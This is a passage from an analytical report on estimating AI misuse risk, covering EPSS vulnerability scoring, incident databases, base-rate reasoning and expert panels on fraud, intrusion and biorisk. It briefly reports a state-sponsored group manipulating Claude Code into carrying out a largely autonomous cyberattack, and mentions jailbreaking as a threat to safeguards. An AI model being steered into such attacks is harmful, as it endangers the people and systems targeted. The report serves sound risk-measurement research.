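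A score can also change when the threat has not. Parla describes how the version 2 score for Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, fell by more than 30 points when someone removed a module from the attack toolkit Metasploit, and recovered about 25 days later when the module returned. New exploit code was appearing elsewhere the whole time.

Companies that build EPSS into their products can also spoil its calibration. Empirical Security's *Risk Model Slop* criticizes vendors who raise or lower scores to reflect news reports or a customer's network but still present them as probabilities. The post gives no measurements. Suppose, though, that 1,000 flaws score 2% each, and attackers exploit 15 of the 500 that affect machines exposed to the internet and five of the others. A vendor who triples the scores of the exposed flaws improves the ranking, because those flaws are more likely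 to be exploited. But the scores now imply 40 exploited flaws when there are 20, so any estimate of losses based on them is double what it should be.

Empirical Security's remedy is to train a model on each organisation's own data, a service in which it has a commercial interest. A single company usually records few successful attacks, so it may have too little data to fit such a model. Vendors could instead compare their altered scores with outcomes across many customers and rescale the scores accordingly.

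### The flood of new flaws in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Anthropic also published a security guide that month, which advised companies to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue first and "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest". Roytman, one of the creators of EPSS, quotes the advice in *Predict, Don't Enumerate* and believes it was the first time a leading AI company had publicly endorsed a specialised predictive model for defence.

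APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a mid-year update from FIRST, the association that publishes EPSS scores. Published flaws (CVEs) were running 46% above FIRST's forecast and were on course to reach about 66,000 for the year, because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. The number with confirmed exploitation was largely flat, as was the number with an EPSS score above 10%.

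Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting level of 1.4%. The two groups differ in size and follow different disclosure rules, but Mosk found a similar proportional drop over three months when he compared the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China. In that comparison, the number of exploited flaws did not change.

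Most of the drop came from zero-days, which suggests that defenders were finding some flaws before attackers did, so those flaws can be scored while there is still time to act. But a forecaster who kept giving the Glasswing firms' flaws a 1.4% chance of exploitation would have overestimated the risk almost threefold. Most of the inputs to EPSS version 3 identified the software's maker, so a model fitted to earlier years could make this kind of mistake.

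The number of high scores stayed flat, which suggests that EPSS did not flag the extra flaws in bulk, but this doesn't show whether the exploited ones still ranked near the top. The strongest direct evidence is Empirical Security's comparison of versions 4 and 5, which used data from 4 May 2026, less than a month after Anthropic announced the programme. The company refitted the model and improved its calibration for version 5, released in June. Martinuz and Ceravolo's latest group contains only flaws published before April, so it does not test the model on the extra ones. EPSS also does not score flaws that firms have found but not disclosed. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still undisclosed.

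### What made EPSS possible

EPSS could be built, tested and corrected because five conditions held:

1. **A numbered unit.** Every published flaw has a CVE number, so different organisations can match their records, and the list of all flaws supplies the denominator.
2. **A shared label.** The data suppliers all record the same kind of event, an attempt to exploit a particular CVE.
3. **Many cases.** Sensors detect attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month.
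4. **Quick feedback.** Each forecast can be checked after 30 days.
5. **Public inputs.** Descriptions, references and much exploit code are available for all flaws, whether or not anyone attacks them.

AI-assisted fraud, intrusion and biological attack meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Fraud

The payment is a natural unit for measuring fraud. Banks number their payments and know the total, so they have the exposure data that complaint records lack. Cases are also plentiful, with 22,364 complaints to the FBI mentioning AI in 2025, or about 1,900 a month, and many victims discover a fraud soon enough for a forecaster to learn from it.

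AI misuse would be hard to score this way because it is hard to label. A bank can usually establish that a payment was fraudulent, but not that the voice on the phone was synthetic. A model trained on the FBI's tags would predict which victims mention AI. Input data would also be hard to share, because banks can't publish customers' payment histories the way software flaws are published in the CVE list. They would have to pool confidential data, as the security companies behind EPSS do.

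Until the label improves, a bank could estimate the share of fraud that involves AI without scoring individual payments. If specialists examined recordings from a random sample of 500 confirmed voice frauds and found a cloned voice in 60, the share would be 12%, plus or minus about three points, assuming they can reliably recognise a clone. Multiplying this share by the probability that a given call is fraudulent gives a rough probability that the call is AI-assisted fraud, though it ignores differences between customers.

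Deloitte tried to score 26 types of fraud for their exposure to generative AI, but its ratings resemble CVSS more than EPSS. Analysts assigned them from their own knowledge, without a record of AI-assisted cases from which to estimate weights.

### Intrusion

EPSS already covers many attempts to break into computers, including those made with AI. It meets all five conditions for exploitation in general, but it cannot isolate the part due to AI, because sensors record the attack and not how the attacker prepared it. An exploit written by a language model may look the same on the network as one written by a person. EPSS also leaves out intrusions that begin with a stolen password or a misconfigured server, because these have no CVE number.

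A company can decide which flaws to fix without the AI label, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs it, because it has to know how many attacks would not have happened without the model. Mosk could estimate the effect of access on defenders because he knew which firms had the model and when they got it. No comparable list exists for attackers, who have good reason to hide which tools they use.

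An AI company could instead score user accounts by estimating the chance that it will detect each one being used for intrusion in the next 30 days. Accounts are numbered, their total is known, and feedback is quick. But the company's own detectors would supply the labels, so misuse they can't recognise would count as no misuse, the same weakness that Spring found in EPSS. The score would also miss attackers who run openly available models on their own machines, because they have no account.

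### Biological attack

Biological attacks meet almost none of the conditions for scoring forecasts this way. There is no list of would-be attackers or plots, and the few people planning an attack would be hidden among a great many legitimate researchers. Forecasters could instead estimate the probability of an AI-assisted attack somewhere in the world each month. These forecasts could be checked quickly, but they would provide almost no feedback because nearly every month would pass without an attack.

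The first version of EPSS used 16 inputs, and its data included 921 exploited flaws. Even at one AI-assisted biological attack a year, it would take more than 900 years to collect as many cases. Cases would also be hard to label, because investigators would have to establish both that an outbreak was deliberate and that AI had helped to cause it. Making the inputs public would be dangerous too, because a ranking of pathogens by how likely attackers are to succeed with them would help attackers.

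A model could instead predict an earlier, more common event, such as a DNA order that a supplier's screening flags as suspicious. Orders are numbered, their total is known, and suppliers could check the forecasts within weeks. But turning the chance of a flagged order into the chance of an attack would require knowing how often flagged orders lead to attacks, and no record of past attacks is long enough to show that.

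## What incident records can say about how often AI is misused

An analyst who wants a base rate for AI misuse has to use records that other people compile for their own purposes, because there is no register like the CVE list for software flaws, with a number for every case and a known total. The main records are databases of news stories about AI, AI developers' reports on abuse of their products, and victims' complaints.

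### How each record counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Only 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of them passed on articles they happened to read.

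The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the much larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated stories. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a fraud twice if newspapers cover both the arrest and the trial.

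The AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another curated collection. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AIID and AIAAIC include events that nearly or potentially caused harm, while the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. If an employee recognizes that a voice is cloned and refuses to pay, the attempt can count as an incident under the AIID and AIAAIC definitions but is at most a hazard under the OECD's.

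In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three collections in September 2026. They removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred and combined entries that described the same event. That left 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD alone. The merged total is smaller than the OECD's own count a few months earlier, so many of the raw entries must be duplicates or stories without harm. The merged set still mixes misuse with accidents and system errors.

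AI developers see misuse more directly, because it happens on their own systems. They publish threat reports on people they have caught, and some also publish the number of accounts they have banned. In November 2025 Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into carrying out a large cyberattack with little human involvement. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches used Anthropic's records of 793 confirmed "threat actors" between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor had asked for help with about 15 attack techniques. But each developer decides what counts as misuse, how hard to look for it and what to publish.

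| Record | What it counts | Who supplies the cases | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Volunteers, mostly from the news | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| OECD monitor | Harm linked to AI, with hazards listed separately | Software that sorts news articles | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Editors and the public | 2,872 incidents together with the AIID (September 2026) |
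| Developers' reports | Users the company has caught | The company's own monitoring | 793 threat actors at Anthropic in a year |
| FBI complaints | Complaints that refer to AI | Victims | 22,364 complaints, $893 million (2025) |

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents on record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = E × h × r

E is exposure, the number of opportunities for harm; h is the share of those opportunities that end in harm; and r is the share of harms that somebody records. Only the count on the left side of the equation is observed.

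Suppose criminals make a million scam calls with cloned voices in one year, one call in 1,000 succeeds, and 2% of the successes reach a database. The database gains 20 entries. The next year the criminals make two million calls, one in 2,000 succeeds, and journalists are more interested, so 4% of the successes reach the database. It gains 40 entries. The yearly count has doubled, although there are still 1,000 victims and each call is half as likely to succeed.

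It is also hard to estimate how often AI is misused because it is unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures, or one failure that harms many people, should count as one incident or many. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search the AIID for investment scams in the United States that involved deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). It found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented somewhere between 23 and 970,166 victims, because some described a single case and others a wave of fraud.

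### What distorts the counts

Databases built from news reports favour events that are dramatic, new, in English and obviously connected to AI. The news can also draw on these databases in turn. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model for criminals. Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts this episode as a sign of public demand for statements about risk. It also shows how easily the press can report an informal reading of news stories as a research finding.

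Companies under-report incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with American securities regulators, and found that the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them. Few laws require companies to report incidents. California's law covers only catastrophic harm and a few other critical events at the largest developers, so most fraud would fall outside it.

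Victims often stay silent too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local consumer organisation. At that rate, the FBI's 22,364 complaints would represent about 466,000 victims.

Estimating total losses from complaints takes a smaller multiplier than estimating the number of victims, because people who lose a lot are more likely to complain. The FBI received about 3% as many online fraud complaints in 2025 as the number of victims Gallup projected from its survey, but the losses reported in those complaints were 26% of the projected losses. If AI-assisted fraud follows the same pattern, the $893 million in losses reported in complaints that refer to AI corresponds to about $3.4 billion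 in actual losses.

This partly answers the bank's question of whether AI-assisted fraud cost Americans more than $1 billion in 2025. Even if AI played no part in two thirds of the tagged losses, the corrected total would still be over $1 billion. The multiplier is uncertain, though. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares a $150 billion estimate of online fraud against Americans with the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI, a ratio of about seven. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) puts reported scams at $15.9 billion and cites estimates above $500 billion, a ratio of more than 30. Any of these multipliers would give the same answer to the bank's question, but an estimate of the total could be almost ten times too high or too low.

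The share of victims who complain can also change. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, received a few thousand complaints a month in its early days and now averages a few thousand a day. Complaints rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Either more crime or greater awareness of where to complain would produce such a rise.

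Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases usually lack the sensitive information needed to find an incident's cause, such as a record of what the AI system did. Readers of misuse records therefore often can't tell which model a criminal used, or whether using it made any difference.

The opposite approach is to assume that AI is always involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does this for sophisticated attacks on the financial sector, on the grounds that almost all attackers now use AI for something. That may well be true, but the count of AI-enabled attacks then becomes a count of all attacks, and a government can't use it to tell how many attacks a model has added.

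The number of accounts a developer bans depends on how well it detects misuse, as well as on how much misuse there is. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a chatbot in each of two years, and the company improves its detectors so that they catch 50% of those accounts instead of 20%. Bans rise from 200 to 500 with no change in misuse. A company that stopped looking for misuse would report the fewest bans. It is therefore risky to use bans to compare two developers, or to track one developer over time unless it also publishes how its detection has changed.

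### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a procedure for separating these factors. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods, and to grade the evidence for each estimate:

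1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Incident databases supply only a minimum estimate of harm. Harm per opportunity for misuse rises when total harm grows faster than exposure and falls when exposure grows faster, even if total harm is still rising. The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges and calculates how often each conclusion holds. If the harm and exposure estimates have different evidence grades, the weaker grade applies to the final result.

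The procedure works well for self-driving cars in the United States, where regulators collect crash reports. Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. The simulation gave a 91% chance that the distance driven had grown while harm per mile had fallen.

The framework classed both of its questions about misuse as impossible to determine, because "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". The first concerned data breaches at large financial firms caused by AI-enabled attacks. Verizon's records show such breaches falling from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects which organisations contributed data in each year, and no source counts attempted attacks. The second concerned deepfake investment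 scams. Losses were clearly growing, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached.

Declining to estimate is sensible, and it shows which number is missing. The framework still includes a guess that exposure to deepfake scams grew faster than harm from them, perhaps because people are learning to spot the fakes. This guess rests partly on a reported 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres. Such figures depend on what security companies' own products detect, so they have the same detection problem as developers' bans.

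### Correcting for late reports and media attention

Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from disease surveillance, where officials also work with late and incomplete counts. They first correct for reporting delay. If 60% of incidents usually reach the database within three months, and it holds 12 incidents for a month that ended three months ago, the true total is probably about 20. They then adjust for exposure and for public attention, measured by how often people search for the topic on Google. Finally, they use an algorithm to detect lasting changes in the adjusted counts.

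Abraham and colleagues tested the approach on self-driving cars because California's records come close to a true count of collisions. State law requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database added zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20, but no delay of up to six months made it statistically significant, so late reporting was not the main problem. When the researchers sorted the months into phases, such as rapid growth or a steady high level, the phases in the two sources matched in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance.

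Some of this mismatch is due to chance, since monthly counts between zero and four vary even when nothing has changed. But the records for most kinds of misuse are just as sparse. For example, the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 average fewer than three a month.

Delay is also hard to measure. Allmendinger and colleagues could find the date the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database, which hides any delay.

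Abraham and colleagues then applied the method to deepfakes, where no official count exists. They measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. The shift still appeared after many changes to the model's settings.

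That makes the shift unlikely to be a quirk of one setting, but it doesn't show that harm per opportunity rose. Programmers' bookmarks are a poor measure of how many people criminals approach. Adjusting for public attention may also remove real harm, because people search for deepfakes more when deepfakes hurt more people. Abraham and colleagues also connect the shift to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, which came out only in 2023.

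They conclude that a model cannot classify a risk from incident counts alone, and that experts should read the data alongside what they know of the field. For deepfakes, their rules labelled the recent period as persistent but under control, and they changed the label to uncontrolled because no measure had been shown to reduce the risk. For self-driving cars, they used the AIID's reports to identify one company's arrival in California in 2022 and departure in 2023 as turning points, which roughly match two shifts in the official record. But they had already analysed that record, so this is a weak test of what an expert panel could do without it.

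### An index for insurers

Insurers need a rate because they set premiums by it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wanted an equivalent for AI of road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, each an average of several series set to 1 in 2023:

- The incident index combines AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits over such systems, and figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts, content removals and reports of child abuse material.
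- The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models, which counts twice.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn and without each pair, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures. In that version the ratio rose sharply, partly because the companies had published very little for 2023.

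The companies' figures are the part of the index most closely related to misuse. In the only comparison where incidents and usage come from the same company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12% that year, while the overall index fell by more than half per year on average. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement in OpenAI's ratio. But Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of AI incidents as they become routine, which would make the overall fall look larger than it was.

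Usage is also a poor denominator for misuse. If ten times as many people use chatbots to write letters, and twice as many swindlers use them to write scams, incidents per user fall by 80% even though the public faces twice as many swindlers with chatbots. Victims' exposure is better measured by how often criminals approach them. Usage is a reasonable denominator for errors by the AI system, because each use is another chance for an error.

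Trout and colleagues caution that they have only three yearly data points and that the index shows the direction of change but not the level of risk. They also expect loss records to go out of date quickly as AI systems improve, so they advise insurers to use test results from the systems instead.

### The case for base rates

Supporters of base rates accept that the records are poor but argue that a rough frequency is a better starting point than none. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), a paper on system failure, recommends starting from the rate of harm in the relevant field and revising it as incidents accumulate. Epidemiologists have long worked with incomplete counts, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* quotes official American advice to them to "draw sensible conclusions from imperfect data". Even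 an incomplete count gives a minimum number of cases. If the share of unrecorded cases stays the same from year to year, analysts can also measure the relative change between years. Anyone who doubts the count can check the cases behind it, which is impossible with an expert's private estimate.

Suppose a bank knows from experience that about two in 1,000 customers fall for telephone impersonation each year, and it treats this rate as equivalent to observing 20 frauds among 10,000 customers over a year. After voice cloning becomes cheap, the bank follows 15,000 customers for a year and finds 45 frauds. The revised estimate is (20 + 45) / (10,000 + 15,000), or 2.6 per 1,000. Including the old rate keeps the bank from overreacting to one bad year, and new data gradually outweighs it.

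This works because the bank sees both the frauds and the customers who were not defrauded. The argument that bias cancels out is weaker, because media interest in AI and developers' detection have both changed over time. The Californian comparison is also evidence against it, because the AIID's rises and falls did not match those in the official record.

A single dramatic case also doesn't show how often failures happen. Srivastava and Sah discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. They divide that loss by an estimated maximum loss of $500 million and by 0.9, their figure for the chance that a failure does harm, and infer that the software had a 98% chance of failing. This treats one loss as though it were the average over many launches. The firm could have lost $440 million even if only one launch in 100 went wrong.

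### Fifty years without an event

For the worst kinds of misuse there may be no cases at all. A record of 50 years without a certain kind of attack would be unsurprising whether the true risk was 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The chance of such a record is 0.997^50, or 86%, at the lower risk and 0.985^50, or 47%, at the higher.

Half a century without an attack is only 1.8 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 65%, which is a small change. The difference between the risks matters in practice, because the chance of an attack in the next ten years is 3% at the lower risk and 14% at the higher one. At the higher risk of 1.5% a year, the probability of having no attacks would fall to one in twenty only after about 200 years.

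Statisticians have standard rules for estimating a probability from zero events, but with so little evidence the estimate depends heavily on the choice of rule. For 50 years without an attack, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, which gives 1/52, or 1.9% a year. Jeffreys's rule adds half a year of each and gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%.

Analysts who start from different base rates can still disagree widely after revising them against the same records. Suppose one starts with an annual probability of 0.3% and another with 1.5%, and each gives that figure as much weight as 100 years of records. After 50 years without an incident, the first estimate falls to 0.3/150, or 0.2%, and the second to 1.5/150, or 1.0%. Both have fallen by a third, but the second is still five times the first.

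The useful record of AI misuse is short, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Earlier years can help estimate how often people attempt catastrophic attacks without AI, but not how much AI adds to the risk. If the yearly risk of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack had been 1.5% since ChatGPT's release, the chance of four years without one would have been 94%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without an attack rule out only yearly risks above 53%. Almost everyone believes the risk is far lower, but they base this on other evidence, such as how hard the attacks are to carry out.

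### Where the records are good enough

The data are best for fraud. Complaints and surveys together support a rough estimate of yearly losses, and they make it likely that losses from AI-assisted fraud passed $1 billion in the United States in 2025. They can't yet show whether losses are rising or falling, and a second year of AI tags will help only if victims haven't become much quicker to suspect AI. A bank can make better estimates from its own payment records and a checked sample of frauds.

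Records of computer break-ins are good enough to estimate how often attackers exploit known flaws and, roughly, how often firms in a given sector suffer a breach. They can't be used to estimate how many of those attacks would have failed, or never happened, without AI. Developers' reports show that criminals and states use AI in attacks and what they ask it to do, but not how often they do so.

Incident databases can show that a kind of misuse exists and give a minimum number of cases. This is useful when a misuse is new, as with the first deepfake scams, and the question is whether anyone is doing it. For weapons capable of mass casualties, a base rate can describe past attempts made without AI, but any estimate of what AI adds has to come from other evidence.

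## What expert panels say about AI misuse

When there are too few records to calculate a base rate, researchers usually ask a panel of experts. Organisers can simply survey the experts and average their answers. But experts tend to be overconfident, and in open discussion they often defer to senior colleagues. Careful organisers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. The best-known procedures are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's method.

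### How organisers run a panel

Experts in a Delphi study answer repeated rounds of questions anonymously. Saeri and colleagues, who used three rounds to rank AI risks, explain that anonymity reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform. Exchanging reasons also lets experts who misread a question correct themselves, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect real differences of opinion. The method is common in AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024.

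The evidence for Delphi comes mostly from experiments. Rowe and Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so these results are weak evidence of how well Delphi works for specialists forecasting crime.

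*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for AI risks. Each expert studies the background material alone and gives a first estimate with written reasons. The organisers then lead a discussion of the questions on which the experts differ most. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these. Experts don't have to agree with the group or change their minds. They answer in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Considering both extremes before giving a best guess reduces overconfidence.

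In 2018 Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol on 76 people, who forecast 14 measurable outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved them further. This is better evidence than tests using general knowledge questions, because the participants made real forecasts. But the results may not carry over to AI misuse, because people who misuse AI can change their behaviour to avoid detection.

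Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below them 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would have about one answer fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An information score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is too low.

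Suppose Ann has a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1.2, while Ben scores 0.05 and 2.0. Multiplying each person's two scores gives Ann a weight of 0.6 and Ben a weight of 0.1. If Ann gives an event a 1% chance and Ben gives it 8%, the plain average is 4.5% and the weighted average is 2%.

Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 commissioned expert-panel studies in 2017. They weighted the experts by their performance on some of each study's test questions and checked the weights on the rest. Performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones on the combined score in 26 of the studies. The performance-weighted panels scored higher because their ranges were narrower, though they were somewhat less well calibrated.

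Test questions that resemble the real one are hard to find for AI misuse. For fraud, organisers could ask about next year's complaints to the FBI. For a biological attack, they would have to ask about related topics, such as how often DNA suppliers flag an order, and skill at answering those questions may not carry over to estimating the risk of an attack. The three panels below all weight their members equally.

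### The 2025 biological risk study

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of these experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The researchers also asked 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments.

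Participants gave a baseline estimate, then new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated ability by early 2026. The median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. The superforecasters' results were similar.

The fivefold increase is an imperfect measure of uplift. As worded, the event could include an epidemic that began with a laboratory accident. The 1.5% is also conditional on AI passing the test early, in which case AI would probably be ahead in other ways too, so some of the increase may reflect faster progress in general rather than this particular ability.

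A single forecaster can consistently hold both estimates only if they give the ability at most a one in five chance of arriving by early 2026, since 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. A group's medians don't have to be consistent in this way, but these are, because most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, AI had probably also reached a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

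So the panel was wrong by more than five years about something its members knew well. The 1.5% could be taken as the panel's real forecast, since its condition had been met. But experts who misjudged how hard the test was may also have misjudged what passing it means, and if AI can match virologists on it this early, the test may be a poorer sign of danger than they supposed. The panel's two answers cannot settle which reading is right. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 when the institute later told them the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance.

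Another comparison raises doubts about how well the experts could tell the scenarios apart. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. That is lower than their estimate for a good test score, although the influenza scenario sounds far more dangerous. With a panel of 46, the gap could be due to chance, but the experts may still have been answering a vaguer question about how worrying AI had become.

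In the influenza scenario, the estimated risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with three safeguards in place. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), the law would make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders, and the most capable models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download and alter them. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. Nobody has observed them working against a real attacker, so the estimate is as much a judgment about policy as a forecast.

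### The MIT study of 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, run largely from MIT, covers 24 risks, three of which are kinds of misuse: cyberattacks and weapons, fraud and targeted manipulation, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance. Of its 272 participants, 163 were among the 826 people Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through colleagues' nominations. The others volunteered or came through professional networks. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

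For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. The estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21% if present practices continue, and 12% if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues described those precautions only briefly, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

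The average of 21% has a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%, which shows how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. The individual answers varied more. At least 34 people answered, and an interval this wide from 34 answers implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. With more respondents, the standard deviation would be larger, up to about 40 points with 163. A spread in this range could arise if eight experts in ten said 5% and the other two said 85%, which would give an average of 21% but a median of 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

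Experts may disagree partly because the event is defined so broadly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from national programmes for autonomous weapons to one person misusing an ordinary chatbot, and a catastrophe could be mass deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democracy. During pilot testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A risk that costs $10 billion a year would still reach half the new threshold in five years, so an expert who added up the years would give a much higher probability than one who pictured a single attack.

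### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts new questions to the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was about major risks.

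For one question, experts forecast the total cybercrime losses that the public would report to the FBI under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The first two rows of the table give the median forecasts. The third row extrapolates the growth in reported losses from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, about 27% a year.

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
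| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth of 2022–2025 continues | $26 billion | $42 billion | $86 billion |

The experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow. Many gave deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages as reasons. Even with rapid progress, they expected losses to grow by only about 22% a year, more slowly than over the previous three years, so their $70 billion forecast is lower than a simple extension of the trend. They may be right to expect a slowdown, since few crimes grow by a quarter every year for a decade. They also gave a one in four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach $93 billion.

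The forecast for 2026 losses is 24% higher in the rapid-progress scenario. This is odd, because the year was nearly half over when the survey closed, and how far AI gets by 2030 can have little effect on losses in 2026. Experts may have reasoned that a world headed for rapid progress would already have more capable criminals, or they may have felt that the worse scenario called for a higher number in every year.

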